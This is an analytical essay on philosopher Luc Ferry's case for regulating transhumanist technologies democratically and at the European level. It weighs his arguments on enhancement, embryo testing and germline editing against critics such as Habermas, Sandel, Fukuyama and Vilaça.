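# Luc Ferry on the democratic and European regulation of transhumanist technology

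## What does Luc Ferry mean by transhumanism?

Transhumanism is a movement to improve human capacities and lengthen healthy life through technology. Its supporters look to gene editing, stem cells, implants and artificial intelligence, and they want doctors to do more than cure the sick. Luc Ferry, a French philosopher born in 1951 who served as education minister from 2002 to 2004, shares much of that programme. He thinks the law should permit some uses of these technologies and forbid others, rather than ban them all or leave them to the market. He wants these rules to be set above the national level, after public debate.

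Ferry makes his argument in three texts. In *La révolution transhumaniste* (2016), he discusses human enhancement alongside companies such as Uber and Airbnb because he thinks medicine and the economy both now need regulation. The eight-page article *Qu'est-ce que le transhumanisme?* (2023) is more combative. It defines the movement and defends it against critics who call it eugenics as soon as it is mentioned. *IA* (2025), a book on artificial intelligence, has chapters on conscious machines, immortality and regulation. Ferry describes transhumanism slightly differently in the first two texts, and the difference affects what a law would have to cover.

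### From repair to improvement

In Ferry's account, medicine has followed a single model since antiquity, in which doctors repair bodies damaged by disease or accident. The introduction to his 2016 book (published in Spanish by Alianza Editorial as *La revolución transhumanista*) likens the Greek physician to the judge, because each restored a known order, one in the body and the other in society. Transhumanists want medicine to go further and raise people's capacities when there is no illness to cure, which English-language writers call enhancement. They add that doctors have been doing this for years without much fuss. Cosmetic surgeons, for example, treat ugliness, which is not a disease. It is also hard to say whether a vaccine, or a drug against the decay of old age, heals people or improves them.

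Ferry borrows from transhumanist writers the example of two men who are both about 1.45 metres tall. One is short because of a childhood illness, while the other is healthy and has short parents. A doctor who follows the therapeutic model would treat only the first, yet both suffer because their society prizes tall people. The distinction between therapy and enhancement depends on the cause of a man's height, but the reason to help him is his distress, which is the same whatever the cause. The objection that society is at fault, not anybody's height, is fair, but it applies equally to treating the man who had been ill, so it does not restore the distinction.

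The retinal chip raises a different difficulty, because its purpose is clearly therapeutic but the result is a hybrid of human and machine. Ferry says about 40,000 people in France have retinitis pigmentosa, an inherited disease that slowly destroys sight. A German company developed a microchip, implanted behind the retina, that turns light into electrical signals, amplifies them and sends them through an electrode to the retina. From there they travel normally along the optic nerve to the brain. Ferry writes that patients recover a large part of their sight, and that one Englishwoman, blind since childhood, felt like a child on Christmas Day. Le Quotidien du médecin's *L'éternité et après*, a review of the book in the medical press, extends the example to people having the eyesight of an eagle, in which case the same kind of device would be an enhancement.

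Ferry considers the question pressing because of a group of technologies known as NBIC: nanotechnology (engineering at the scale of molecules), biotechnology, information technology and cognitive science, in which he includes artificial intelligence and robotics. These fields are converging, and Ferry thought in 2016 that they would probably change medicine and the economy more in forty years than in the previous four thousand.

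Germline modification, a genetic change to sperm, eggs or early embryos, differs from the other uses of these technologies because descendants inherit it. A retinal chip isn't passed on to its owner's children, but a person who grew from an edited embryo could pass the change on to children and grandchildren. The 2016 book opens with a Chinese team's attempt in 2015 to alter the genes of human embryos.

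### The portrait of 2016 and the six ideas of 2023

Because transhumanism has so many factions, Ferry describes it through an "ideal type", a sociologist's term for a simplified model that gathers a thing's characteristic traits. Vilaça (2022), in *Transumanismo*, a critical review of the Brazilian edition, lists the traits Ferry chose in 2016. In this model, transhumanists favour a eugenics of free choice, in which individuals decide what to change in themselves. They believe human nature can be altered, want to overcome death, and trust science and technology to solve the problems of existence. Their rationalism is materialist, determinist and atheist. Their ethics is utilitarian and libertarian, and draws on both neoliberalism and social democracy. Ferry also describes them as egalitarians, supporters of ecology, opponents of speciesism (the preference for one's own species) and heirs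 to the philosophy of deconstruction, who appeal to prudence, democracy and open discussion. Some of these traits are in tension, since the same people want a free market and the principles of a welfare state.

By 2023 Ferry had reduced transhumanism to six ideas, the first being that medicine should enhance people as well as treat them. Doctors would still treat the sick, since cancer kills millions of people a year. But Ferry asks why we should refuse human beings a comparable improvement if farmers may grow maize or wheat with genes that help it survive drought.

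The next aim is a longer life in good health, which Ferry calls the heart of the whole project. Life expectancy at birth has already risen a great deal, mainly because fewer people die young, but transhumanists want to raise longevity, the age a human body can reach. Nobody has lived longer than Jeanne Calment, who reached 122. Transhumanists would like people to live to 130, 140 or even 150, and to stay young during the extra years.

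The evidence that this is possible is thin. In 2016 Ferry conceded that research had produced no real advance against ageing, though work on some fungi and on fruit flies was moving forward. In 2023 he spoke of enormous progress, but his main example dates from 2007, nine years before his 2016 book. Shinya Yamanaka's team had turned specialised adult cells back into stem cells that can develop into many kinds of tissue, work for which Yamanaka shared a Nobel Prize in 2012. Ferry infers that scientists can reverse the ageing of cells. That may be true of cells in a dish, but it is a much larger claim that a person could be healthy at 150. CNRS Le Journal's *Transhumanisme* recalls that a magazine greeted the 2016 book with a headline about living for 300 years, and dismisses such promises as fantasy. Ferry's 2023 target is half that figure, but there is still no human case to support it.

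The third and fourth ideas, on natural inequality and on nature as a moral model, are linked. Welfare states have done much to reduce social inequalities, and transhumanists want to correct natural ones as well, such as the genetic disease that strikes one child and spares another. Ferry adopts their slogan, "from chance to choice", and grants that this may be called eugenics in a sense, but one that would repair what the old eugenics set out to eliminate. The programme makes sense only if nature is not sacred, and Ferry denies that it is even a decent guide. Under natural selection, lions eat the antelope with the broken leg first. Pensions, free hospitals and the protection of disabled people all go against nature, and few people would give them up for that reason. So, in Ferry's view, if doctors could replace the single faulty gene behind a child's disease with a healthy one, they should.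 This argument works well against anyone who holds the genome untouchable, but it doesn't answer critics who fear that only the rich will get to correct their luck.

The next idea is autonomy, which means living by what one chooses. Its opposite is heteronomy, which means living under what comes from outside as fate. Ferry draws a comparison with marriage, which parents and villages once arranged and couples now decide for themselves. Most of Ferry's moral case for enhancement rests on autonomy.

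Sixth, Ferry writes that human beings will not become immortal and that serious transhumanists do not expect them to. Here the article departs from the 2016 portrait, which included the wish to overcome death among the movement's traits.

### Transhumanism without the posthuman

The sixth idea excludes what Ferry calls posthumanism, the hope of leaving the human species behind by living for ever, copying a mind onto a computer or building a machine that thinks and feels. In 2016 he still counted posthumanists as part of the transhumanist movement. The introduction in the Alianza Editorial edition describes two main camps of transhumanists. One wants to strengthen human beings without giving up their humanity, and Ferry places it in a line of humanists from Pico della Mirandola to Condorcet who thought people could perfect themselves without limit. The other, whose best-known figure is the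 engineer Ray Kurzweil, wants a new species, part human and part machine, and breaks completely with humanism. By 2023 Ferry no longer counts the second camp as transhumanist, and he calls its beliefs a deviation of little interest, held by a tiny minority that fascinates journalists.

Ferry gives no figures to show how a great camp became a fringe. The redrawn border is useful in debate, because defenders of longer life no longer have to answer for people who hope to store their consciousness on a USB stick, but it is more doubtful as a description of the movement. The foreword to Besnier (2023) acknowledges that usage has not settled the difference between "transhumanism" and "posthumanism". Besnier still proposes a division close to Ferry's, using "transhumanism" wherever someone enhances human beings and "posthumanism" for whatever would come afterwards. *De l'humain au posthumain* takes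 the opposite view, that transhumanism is the passage from the human to the posthuman and that its supporters want to free people from biology itself. Vilaça agrees with Ferry on the narrower point that a person can hold one position without the other. That makes Ferry's transhumanism a coherent position, though not necessarily the typical one.

Ferry's distinction between ordinary enhancement and the creation of a new species is also somewhat vague. In 2016 he treated the hybrid species as the distinguishing feature of Kurzweil's camp, but in 2023 he counts the joining of humans and machines among the means of ordinary enhancement. A retinal chip is plainly permitted, but he doesn't specify in either text how many such parts a person could carry before he would speak of a new species.

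Ferry divides artificial intelligence in the same way. He uses "weak AI" for systems that perform tasks without consciousness and "strong AI" for systems that would be conscious and have emotions. He explains that people who expect strong AI start from a materialist view of the mind. They reason that if the brain is a very complicated machine, and if consciousness once arose from lifeless matter, then a complex enough network of artificial neurons should one day produce it again. Ferry does not believe this "for a second", but in the article he expresses disbelief more than he offers a counter-argument.

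By Ferry's definition, a system could outdo every human at every task and still be weak AI, so long as it felt nothing. Deprez (2018), by contrast, explains strong AI as AI superior to human thought and does not mention feeling. Readers need Ferry's distinction to follow the 2025 book, because the publisher's summary of it treats ability and consciousness separately. According to that summary, most researchers expect an AI that surpasses people in every field within ten years, while the possibility of conscious machines is listed as a separate question.

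### Vilaça's objections

Vilaça, a researcher at Brazil's Oswaldo Cruz Foundation, recommends the 2016 book as an introduction and agrees with Ferry that enhancement needs regulation, but disputes his description of the movement. Ferry had written that transhumanists regard the therapeutic model of medicine as obsolete. Vilaça answers that they want to keep therapy and add other techniques to it. Ferry can be read more charitably, since the introduction calls outdated the idea that medicine should *only* repair. The 2023 article removes the problem by stating that nobody proposes to give up therapy.

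Part of the objection still holds, though. According to Vilaça, transhumanists see no real boundary between therapeutic and enhancing medicine, because curing someone is already one way of enhancing them. When Ferry spoke in 2023 of adding a new dimension to the therapeutic model, he brought back the boundary that the 2016 example of the two short men was supposed to challenge.

Vilaça also denies that transhumanists have to be atheists. This objection hardly applies to the later text, because atheism is not among the six ideas and Ferry now ascribes materialism to the believers in uploaded minds, whom he has already excluded from the movement. A religious person could accept all six ideas unless they thought God had forbidden changes to the human body. Ferry's tone has changed too. Vilaça had found bias in his talk of an ideology with "prophets" and "sages", but in 2023 Ferry describes the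 founders as genuine scientists and says expressly that they are not ideologues.

Vilaça's complaint that Ferry treats transhumanism as American still applies. In 2016 Ferry presented it as a new ideology from the United States, and the 2023 article repeats that the movement started there in the 1990s. Vilaça traces it instead to Britain, where scholars with ties to Oxford developed it over the twentieth century, and points out that the first two transhumanists Ferry cites, the Swede Nick Bostrom and the Briton Max More, both have Oxford connections. *A French History of Transhumanism* (Deprez, 2021) supports Ferry on the organised movement, giving the same country and decade and naming More as the main influence. Vilaça is more accurate about the ideas, although they also have origins outside Oxford. The book Deprez reviews, by the historian Alexandre Moatti, credits the word "transhumanism"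 to a French engineer, Jean Coutrot, and finds some of the movement's roots in French writing from the 1930s onwards.

Deprez criticizes Moatti for reducing today's transhumanists to More's libertarian wing, which distrusts the state, and overlooking the techno-progressives. These are social democrats who want everyone to benefit from enhancement, and Deprez says they now dominate the movement. Ferry's third idea, which praises the welfare state, fits the techno-progressives far better than it fits More.

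## Why does Ferry reject both a ban and laissez-faire?

Ferry refuses to say whether he is for or against transhumanism as a whole. In the introduction to his 2016 book (French edition, Plon), he complains that the press treats the subject as a yes-or-no question ("pour ou contre"). He finds talk of a transhumanist nightmare as stupid as talk of transhumanist salvation. Since science can have both admirable and dreadful results, he wants people to distinguish between its uses. His test is whether a use makes people more human, and so better, or dehumanises them, perhaps by creating a new species.

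The test is easy to apply to extreme cases, where hardly anyone needs it. A retinal chip passes if it lets a blind mother see her daughters' faces for the first time. A creature that is part human, part machine and part animal fails, and Ferry thinks most people recoil from the idea. The test is harder to apply when parents want a taller child, because we would have to know what makes someone human. Later in the book, Ferry answers that it is freedom, the ability to step back from nature and judge it, which animals lack. On that view a longer healthy life probably passes, because it leaves more time to learn and choose. But the test still doesn't settle the case of the taller child. The German philosopher Jürgen Habermas thinks such a choice damages the child's freedom and Ferry thinks it doesn't, yet both could accept the wording of the test. A regulator could learn from it what to care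 about, but not how to rule on disputed cases.

### The case against a ban

Ferry bases his moral argument on the claims that the genetic lottery is unjust and that nature is not a moral guide. Anyone who wants to stop doctors from correcting a child's bad genetic luck therefore owes the child a better reason than that it is natural.

In 2016, Ferry placed the transhumanist slogan "from chance to choice", the title of a book by the American philosopher Allen Buchanan, in a longer history. Europeans replaced absolute monarchy with parliaments and state religion with personal faith. Each time, people began to decide something they had previously inherited. Ferry sees enhancement as a continuation of this movement and expects any attempt to stop it altogether to fail.

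Opponents often reply that evolution has perfected the human body as a finely balanced whole, and that we shouldn't tamper with it. Ferry quotes Buchanan's answer that evolution is more like a blind tinkerer, patching up short-term problems with no regard for human welfare. But Ferry doesn't fully agree with Buchanan, and when the geneticist Axel Kahn warns that improving one function may upset others, he accepts that scientists must take the danger seriously.

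Ferry also argues that a ban would not last. He asks who could seriously oppose eliminating Alzheimer's, cystic fibrosis and Huntington's disease before birth, even if the only way to do it were to change the human genome irreversibly. Religious objections to assisted reproduction have stopped almost nobody, including believers. He adds that 97% of pregnant women who learn that their child may have Down's syndrome choose an abortion, which he takes as a sign that a certain liberal eugenics is no longer taboo. At most, this shows that a ban would be unpopular. Ferry still needs the moral argument, because a popular practice can be wrong.

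Ferry also addresses the precautionary principle, the idea that society should hold back a technique that might do serious harm even before scientists are sure of the danger. He writes that if we always followed it, not even aspirin would reach the market today. He makes this remark while setting out the transhumanists' reply to fears about germline modification, but he gives no sign of disagreeing with it. Vilaça treats the remark as Ferry's own view and objects that it settles very little, because every medical advance carries some risk.

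The aspirin comparison is a fair objection to a strict version of the principle, since a regulator who demanded proof of no harm would approve almost nothing. But it is a poor guide to germline changes, the case that worries Ferry most. A patient can stop taking aspirin, while a germline change reaches descendants who never agreed to it. Ferry himself calls experiments on germline cells potentially terrifying because they are irreversible.

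Ferry concludes that the burden of proof lies with those who want to prohibit something, and that personal opinion is not enough. He looks for arguments for prohibition in three philosophers he classes as bioconservatives.

### Fukuyama, Sandel and Habermas

Francis Fukuyama, an American political theorist, believes that human rights rest on human nature. In his view, our ideas of justice and the good life depend on traits that the species shares, so altering those traits also damages the basis of morality. He also urges prudence, because a dam or a single crop can upset an ecosystem in ways nobody foresaw, and he thinks tampering with human nature can have unforeseen effects too. He expects parents to follow fashions, with one generation wanting blond children and the next dark-haired ones, and the children may later resent the choice.

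Ferry rejects the first argument, in which Fukuyama tries to derive duties from facts by way of what people want. Fukuyama reasons that if smoking is dangerous and I don't want to die, I ought not to smoke. Ferry answers, with Kant, that this is only advice for people who want to live. A smoker who prefers a short life, and harms nobody else, has broken no moral rule. For Ferry, morality begins when people resist their natural inclinations, which is why parents spend years teaching children to be civil. He lists the massacres of the twentieth century against those who think evolution has made us kind. This is a good reply to Fukuyama's theory of morality, but it doesn't answer the point about the dam, because one can fear unforeseen damage without any theory of rights. Ferry also concedes that refuting Fukuyama isn't enough to justify enhancement.

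Ferry gives more weight to Fukuyama's point that private choices have public costs. If most people chose to live ten years longer with 30% less of their faculties, everyone would have to pay for their care. He responds by asking whether hospitals should stop treating smokers for lung cancer, and at what age they should let the old die. But a health service can decline to fund a new way of extending life without abandoning anyone who is already ill. These questions therefore don't answer Fukuyama's point about costs, which is a better argument for regulation than Ferry allows.

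Michael Sandel, a philosopher at Harvard, dislikes the desire for mastery behind enhancement. He thinks we should regard our talents as given to us, whether by God or by nature. Parents who can't choose their child's traits learn to welcome what they didn't ask for, and they would lose some of this humility if they could choose. Enhancement would also make people responsible for far more. A coach who now blames a basketball player for standing in the wrong place may one day blame him for being too short. Sandel also fears for solidarity. People share the cost of insurance because nobody knows who will fall ill, and if genetic tests could reliably predict it, those with good genes would leave the pool.

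Ferry gives Sandel a much shorter answer. He points out that a child born deaf might blame parents who had refused an available treatment, and that many people would find the complaint legitimate. Otherwise he says the objections deserve serious thought, but predicts that the wish to escape illness, old age and death will probably overcome them. He concludes from this that we must find a path between banning everything and allowing everything. The prediction may well be right, but it doesn't refute Sandel, because healthy people could leave the insurance pool even if everyone welcomed the new medicine.

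Habermas considers genetic intervention from the child's point of view. Parents might give an embryo a gift for mathematics, only for the child to grow up wanting to be a pianist. Adolescents can argue with their upbringing and reject it, but they cannot argue with a genetic programme, which Habermas calls a "mute fact". Children designed in this way might find it harder to understand themselves as free. He would therefore allow a genetic intervention only where we can presume that the future person would consent, by which he means extreme hereditary diseases that doctors can predict with certainty. He wants a democratic legislature to draw up a precise list of permitted interventions. Habermas thus already accepts a kind of regulation, but he disagrees with Ferry about whether the law should ever permit more than therapy.

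Ferry gives four replies, and in each he assumes that the previous one has failed. He first denies that upbringing is easier to escape than genes. Parents impose a mother tongue and a moral outlook, and a child could dispute a genetic choice as much as a choice of school. He also doubts that anyone could order a talent for mathematics, since even the slightest mental activity involves between 8,000 and 11,000 genes. Transhumanists, he says, want general improvements, such as more intelligence. But if so many genes are involved, raising general intelligence looks very difficult too.

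Ferry grants that genes may constrain us more than education does. But once parents can intervene, doing nothing is also a decision, and their children may resent it.

His third reply is the best, because it relies on Habermas's own standard. If presumed consent justifies preventing a disease, it should also justify slowing ageing, since almost nobody wants to grow old and die. Ferry then applies the point to ugliness and short stature, where we can't presume nearly as much agreement.

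Ferry considers his last reply sufficient on its own. Everyone is born into a situation, with genes, a language and a social class they didn't choose, but the situation doesn't determine what they do with it. Marx and Engels were bourgeois and became revolutionaries. Ferry writes that people exercise freedom even in prison. Vilaça calls the four objections pertinent, but if this one were right and no situation could harm a person's freedom, parents who designed a docile child would do nothing wrong in that respect. Yet we condemn people who imprison others, although a prisoner can still make choices. Ferry wants limits on enhancement, so he has reason not to dismiss this worry completely.

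### The case against laissez-faire

In 2016 Ferry is just as hostile to the belief that whatever science makes possible must become real. Competition forces companies to innovate or disappear, so new techniques arrive whether or not anyone has decided they are worth having. He compares this to a bicycle, which falls over if it stops. In 2023 he makes the point in more political terms, arguing that private interests dominate civil society, while the state represents, or at least ought to represent, the general interest. As a republican, he therefore distrusts companies that grow too powerful for politicians to control.

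A free market would also tend to sell longer life to those who could afford it. Ferry quotes the French surgeon and entrepreneur Laurent Alexandre, who predicts two-tier medicine and expects public health systems to struggle once healthy people demand expensive treatment to stay healthy. People already put up with large differences in cars and houses, but Ferry thinks the situation would be explosive if who lived and who died depended on money. Some transhumanists share the worry. Nick Bostrom imagines a privileged group that enhances itself and its children until it has little in common with everyone else, and he considers political measures to prevent this.

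The 2016 book also connects enhancement with the platform economy, and Ferry put both "technomédecine" and "uberisation" in the subtitle. He finds four links:

- Both depend on the same technologies, such as big data, artificial intelligence and 3D printers.
- Both turn constraints into choices. Transhumanists want to choose what the genetic lottery now decides, and a Parisian who can hire a bicycle no longer needs to own one.
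- Both owe a good deal to political liberalism, which ranges here from a mild social-democratic kind to the most extreme.
- Both continue the long democratic movement away from tradition.

Le Quotidien du Médecin sees a political connection between transhumanism and the Uber economy, in an "Anglo-Saxon" belief in free enterprise without state interference. Vilaça denies any intrinsic link. He seems right, since someone could favour gene therapy and detest Uber, and a shared reliance on big data doesn't make the two a single cause.

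The comparison still shows how Ferry thinks about regulation. Uber drivers claim the right to earn a living, and taxi drivers who paid a fortune for a licence complain of unfair competition, both with good reason. France banned UberPop, a cheap service with unlicensed drivers, and Ferry likens this to stopping the Amazon with a tea strainer. Yet he would protect the people who lose their livelihoods, through training instead of trying to save their old jobs. The analogy is weakest on reversibility, which matters most for germline modification, because a government can rewrite bad taxi rules but can't easily remove a gene that people have already inherited.

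Ferry sees no conflict between such limits and his economic liberalism. He defends the free market because he thinks no other system produces wealth, but that doesn't mean the market should decide what companies may sell. He also considers law compatible with autonomy. In 2016 he adopts Rousseau's definition of freedom as obedience to a law one has prescribed for oneself, so citizens who debate and adopt a rule are exercising their autonomy together. A libertarian will object that the outvoted minority didn't prescribe the rule for themselves. Ferry's demand for argued reasons weakens this objection a little, because it gives the minority some protection against rules based on mere distaste.

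### Did Ferry change his mind?

Ferry's 2016 book is full of monsters and "abyssal" questions, and Le Quotidien du Médecin came to share his fears. In it he calls regulation the key word and devotes the conclusion to it. But his 2023 article gives regulation a single sentence, which says that laws must provide a framework for transhumanism, as for every freedom.

Ferry's use of the Greek word *hubris*, meaning arrogant excess, shows the change. In 2016 he says we must regulate to save humanity from hubris and set limits to "Promethean man". In 2023 he uses the word in his account of the ancient outlook, which taught people to accept old age as part of the natural order. He quotes Cicero in favour of acceptance, then counters that ageing gradually takes away what a lifetime of education has given us.

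Ferry's position changed less than his tone between 2016 and 2023. By 2016 he had already answered Habermas and admitted that he would like ten more years of life himself. His worst fears then were posthuman hybrids and irreversible genetic changes. In his 2023 article, he no longer counts the posthumanists as part of the movement, and he recommends replacing a faulty gene without mentioning irreversibility. The article is a short polemic, so it is not surprising that he doesn't dwell on dangers. But irreversibility was one of his best reasons for wanting limits, and without it he does little to explain why enhancement needs more regulation than anything else we are free to do.

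### Moral and political critics

In a polemic for Israel National News, the journalist Giulio Meotti accuses Ferry of praising a quasi-divine power over biology in his 2016 book and endorsing a eugenics that recalls Hitler. He quotes Ferry's question about who could seriously object and applies it to the abortion of children with Down's syndrome, but in the Plon edition Ferry asks it about eliminating diseases such as Alzheimer's. Meotti also leaves out Ferry's case for limits.

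Underneath the abuse, there is a real difficulty with Ferry's defence that the new eugenics repairs people, whereas the old kind eliminated them. His evidence that the public accepts the new kind is the abortion figure, but abortion doesn't repair anyone. He also argues, against Habermas, that it is irresponsible to have a child who will suffer and die early if one can avoid it. That may be defensible, but it is a view about which children should be born, and the contrast between repair and elimination doesn't cover it.

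Other critics care less about Ferry's motives than about the questions that an ethics of individual choice leaves out. Hunyadi (2015), a philosopher at Louvain, wrote *Le défi politique du posthumanisme* before Ferry's book appeared, and uses "posthumanism" for the whole enhancement movement. He takes robots as his example. Committees check that each machine is safe and protects privacy, but nobody is responsible for asking whether we want to live in a society that leaves its children and old people to machines. We get used to one device after another until we already live in that society. He proposes a European "Parliament of ways of life" to ask the question, but isn't much concerned at this stage with how it would work.

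Ferry could accept much of this. He too complains that competition drives history without a purpose, and he wants an organised public discussion. But his test applies most naturally to one use at a time, whereas Hunyadi worries about the cumulative effect of many acceptable uses. Ferry would have to count that effect among the legitimate reasons for a limit, and nothing in his rule about argued reasons prevents him from doing so.

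The sociologist Nicolas Le Dévédec objects that enhancement takes the place of politics. In a September 2016 article for *Le Figaro*, summarised by the bioethics news site Gènéthique, he argues that Enlightenment thinkers wanted to improve society, while transhumanists want to change human beings to fit society as it is. Even if enhancement were perfectly safe and everyone had fair access to it, he would still ask whether it was desirable.

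Ferry would answer that we can do both. He wants to correct natural inequalities as well as social ones, and no reform of schools or hospitals will replace a defective gene. That seems right for serious disease, but it is less convincing when people seek enhancement to compete. Sandel describes parents who improve their children for fear that the neighbours' children will get ahead. If every family did this, nobody would gain an advantage, and it might be wiser to change the competition instead.

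Ferry presents the two sides and remarks that the discussion is far from over, but Vilaça objects that he never establishes which side has the better reasons. Ferry would reply that the conflict is tragic in the same sense as Sophocles' *Antigone*, where Antigone wants to bury her brother, Creon wants to uphold the law of the city, and each has a legitimate claim. Most people who support or oppose enhancement also act in good faith, Ferry says, so only compromise can settle the matter.

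But a compromise still has to settle on a position between the two sides, and even Ferry thinks that Antigone's claim proves superior in the end. Vilaça also overstates his case a little, because Ferry does take sides on particular arguments. He says that Fukuyama's attempt to base morality on nature wouldn't hold up for three seconds, and he declares his own last reply to Habermas decisive. Nearly all of these verdicts go against the bioconservatives. In his chapter on them, Ferry argues in detail against their restrictions but never makes an equally detailed argument for one of his own.

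## What rules does Ferry propose, and who should make them?

Ferry comes closest to writing rules of his own in the conclusion of the Plon edition of 2016. Most of that chapter deals with globalisation, the quarrel between optimists and pessimists, and Greek tragedy, and he leaves his proposals for the last few pages. He had campaigned for one of them in the late 1980s, and he added two brief remarks in 2023. Few are specific enough for a lawmaker to use:

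| Proposal | Date | How specific it is |
|---|---|---|
| Let doctors test IVF embryos for serious hereditary diseases | Late 1980s, 2016 | A concrete rule, largely in force in France by 2016 |
| Forbid such tests when parents merely prefer a certain trait | 2016 | A concrete rule, also largely in force |
| Set up a permanent parliamentary commission on new technologies | 2016 | A definite body, but without stated powers |
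| Create a ministry of innovation | 2016 | An example, offered partly as a symbol |
| Keep ethics committees to an advisory role | 2016 | Clear about who should not decide |
| Forbid nothing without argued reasons | 2016 | A principle for lawmakers |
| Make the rules at European level, at least | 2016 | An appeal, with no treaty or agency |
| Replace the single faulty gene behind a child's disease | 2023 | A use he approves, not a draft rule |
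| Regulate transhumanism by law, like any other freedom | 2023 | An appeal |

### Embryo testing and late motherhood

Embryo testing is the only technique whose workings Ferry describes in any detail. Doctors fertilise several eggs in the laboratory, test the embryos for a disease such as cystic fibrosis, and implant only healthy ones. Without this technique, a couple at risk has to wait for a test on the fetus and then decide whether to have an abortion. In the late 1980s, Ferry defended embryo testing in several *Le Monde* articles, some written with the fertility doctor René Frydman. Religious opponents and part of the left saw it as eugenics. In 2016 he agrees that it is a form of eugenics but still defends it.

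Under the arrangement he supports, only certain hospitals may offer the test. Medical teams, with outside members if necessary, discuss each case with the patients and set the limits. They allow testing for serious hereditary diseases and refuse requests made only for convenience. They must work openly and submit to a rigorous evaluation.

Ferry uses this example against the "slippery slope" argument that testing for cystic fibrosis will lead to parents choosing their child's sex or eye colour. He rightly answers that a law can allow the test and forbid such choices, but he says little about why it should forbid them. His reason is that we should not give in to the fantasy of the perfect child, which sounds a lot like Sandel's complaint about mastery. The rule also needs a firm line between therapy and convenience, and Ferry's own example of the two short men made that line look arbitrary.

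Ferry demands much stronger reasons from people who want to stop women having IVF after the menopause. French law at the time reserved assisted reproduction for infertile couples, and he thought most French people were against extending it to older women. He finds their reasons poor. They argue that the menopause is natural, but he replies that HIV is natural too. They object that a twenty-year-old might have a mother of eighty, but he points out that nobody stops men from becoming fathers late in life. He accepts that children may well be better off with younger parents, but says they are certainly better off without alcoholic parents too, and no state requires a licence to have children. Ferry thinks it unreasonable to have a child at eighty, but he would sooner trust people's good sense than have the law reach so far into private life.

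The same argument seems to count against a ban on choosing eye colour, since parents who want a blue-eyed child do that child less harm than alcoholic parents do. Ferry's principle therefore works mainly against prohibitions, including one he supports. Surrogate motherhood raises the same problem for him. He opposes legalising it but says that his hostility alone would not justify a law against it, and he gives no other reason.

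Ferry says the law could ban genetic modification, limit it to therapy, or allow enhancement too. If it allowed enhancement, someone would have to decide which improvements to permit, for whom, for what purpose and at what price. He says an enlightened state must answer these questions, but he doesn't answer them himself.

In his annex on the science, Ferry agrees with the physician Alain Fischer, who told the magazine *L'Obs* in December 2015 that correcting diseased embryos was pointless because doctors could already select healthy ones. Ferry limits his agreement to the situation as it stood. He adds that germline modification is far more dangerous than selection but also more promising, since it might eradicate a disease for good. These points could support a reasonable rule that allows research but forbids births from edited embryos for as long as selection is sufficient, though Ferry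 doesn't propose one.

### Why parliament should decide

Ferry does not want politicians to pass these questions to ethics committees, whose legitimacy and effectiveness he puts at close to zero. The committees come from civil society, which he distrusts as the home of private interests. Firms are even less suitable. In 2023 Ferry described the American and Chinese technology giants, from Google to Huawei, as richer and more powerful than most states. He doesn't think families can decide privately either, because some changes to human beings would affect everyone.

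Ferry's call for regulation comes from a worry he calls "democratic dispossession". In the eighteenth century, people hoped that science would make them freer and happier and that democracy would let them direct their history together. Ferry thinks global competition has taken that control away, because it changes everyone's life although nobody voted for the result. He adds that democracies did this to themselves, with no outside enemy imposing it. Public decisions about what to allow would give citizens back some control.

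Ferry says more about the quality of the public debate than about its form. He demands argued reasons for a law, and these must also hold for people who disagree with it. His example is the prohibition of murder, which even a killer can see the point of once he thinks of the people he loves. Experts and intellectuals from every discipline would inform the debate. But Ferry doesn't mention a referendum, a citizens' assembly or a formal consultation, so most citizens would take part only by voting and following the debate.

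Ferry thinks new technologies escape democratic control because they develop very fast and few outsiders understand them. The politicians would first have a lot to learn, since any one of the NBIC fields could take a lifetime to study. His annex is a primer for such readers and explains, for instance, that sequencing a human genome cost 3 billion dollars in 2000 and about 3,000 dollars by 2016. He wants members of the commission to spend time learning about these technologies instead of repeating nineteenth-century arguments between socialists and liberals. In its 2017 notice of the book, Interacció, a website of Barcelona's provincial council, listed the ignorance of politicians and the public and the size of the lobbies as obstacles.

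This position is awkward because Ferry takes the decision away from committees that know something about the subject and gives it to politicians he considers almost completely ignorant of it. He could fairly reply that politicians can learn the subject, while committees have no way to get a mandate from voters. But his own rule on embryo testing leaves the difficult cases to medical teams. Perhaps he wants parliament to set the principle and specialists to apply it, which would be sensible and would give experts much more credit than his remark about committees does.

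French politicians have since begun to discuss at least one of these technologies, AI. According to the publisher's summary of Ferry's 2025 book, no politician had yet grasped what was at stake in it. Pillaud-Vivien (2026) reports in *IA : le débat ne fait que commencer* that the main parties debated AI in Marseille in September 2026, including sovereignty, regulation, data centres and investment. They agreed that France could not do without AI and had to invest in it. The left wanted more regulation and the right wanted to let entrepreneurs get on with their work, a disagreement similar to the old one Ferry hoped to leave behind.

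### Why Europe

Ferry thinks that purely national regulation now makes almost no sense. A ban in Paris means little if the same thing is legal in Brussels or London, as was already the case with assisted reproduction, embryo testing and surrogacy. He thinks the rules should therefore come from "at a minimum" the whole of Europe. The words "at a minimum" have become more important since 2016, because Britain has left the European Union and an EU law would no longer apply in London.

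Ferry also argues more generally that markets are global while politics has stayed national, so a government that relies on national powers alone has less and less effect. He therefore rejects the nationalist answer of "taking back control". He would regain control through bodies more powerful than the nation, and says the European Union could be one if it were not in such a bad state.

Ferry gives no particular task to the European Commission, Parliament or courts, and proposes no treaty. He comes closest to a European proposal when he praises *Human Enhancement*, a 2009 report for the European Parliament written mainly by German and Dutch researchers, as a first attempt to think about limits, which should apply internationally. He doesn't take up any of its recommendations. The report weighed benefits as well as dangers, whereas a 2004 report for the Commission had opposed the genetic improvement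 of human beings because it would create intolerable inequalities, and had wanted new technologies to serve social and political progress instead.

The two new bodies Ferry proposes, the commission and the ministry, would both be French, and he doesn't explain how their work would lead to a European law. They might prepare the position France defends in Brussels, but other governments would bring different positions. Patients travel for treatment because European countries disagree about what to allow.

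At the Marseille debate, the Socialist leader Olivier Faure suggested an international body of scientific experts on AI, like the one for the climate. Such a body would only advise, but the proposal is more specific than anything Ferry says about international institutions, and the body would help with the ignorance he complains of.

### Does the book contain a scheme of regulation?

Near the end of the review, Vilaça admits in passing to having no proposal for regulation, "in line with Ferry", and little hope that states or supranational bodies will have the power, or even the wish, to restrain companies. Vilaça still wants people to think about global rules before some of the techniques exist.

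Vilaça's remark is slightly unfair, because Ferry has a workable rule for embryo testing, names a parliamentary body and tells lawmakers what kind of reasons they need. But the rule mostly describes what French hospitals were already doing, and it covers selecting embryos, not modifying them. He offers no rule for germline changes, life extension or implants, although these subjects led him to call for regulation. He also doesn't say what the penalties would be or who would impose them. Vilaça is right that the book contains no scheme, if a scheme has to specify what a laboratory may do.

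### Artificial intelligence without the conscious machine

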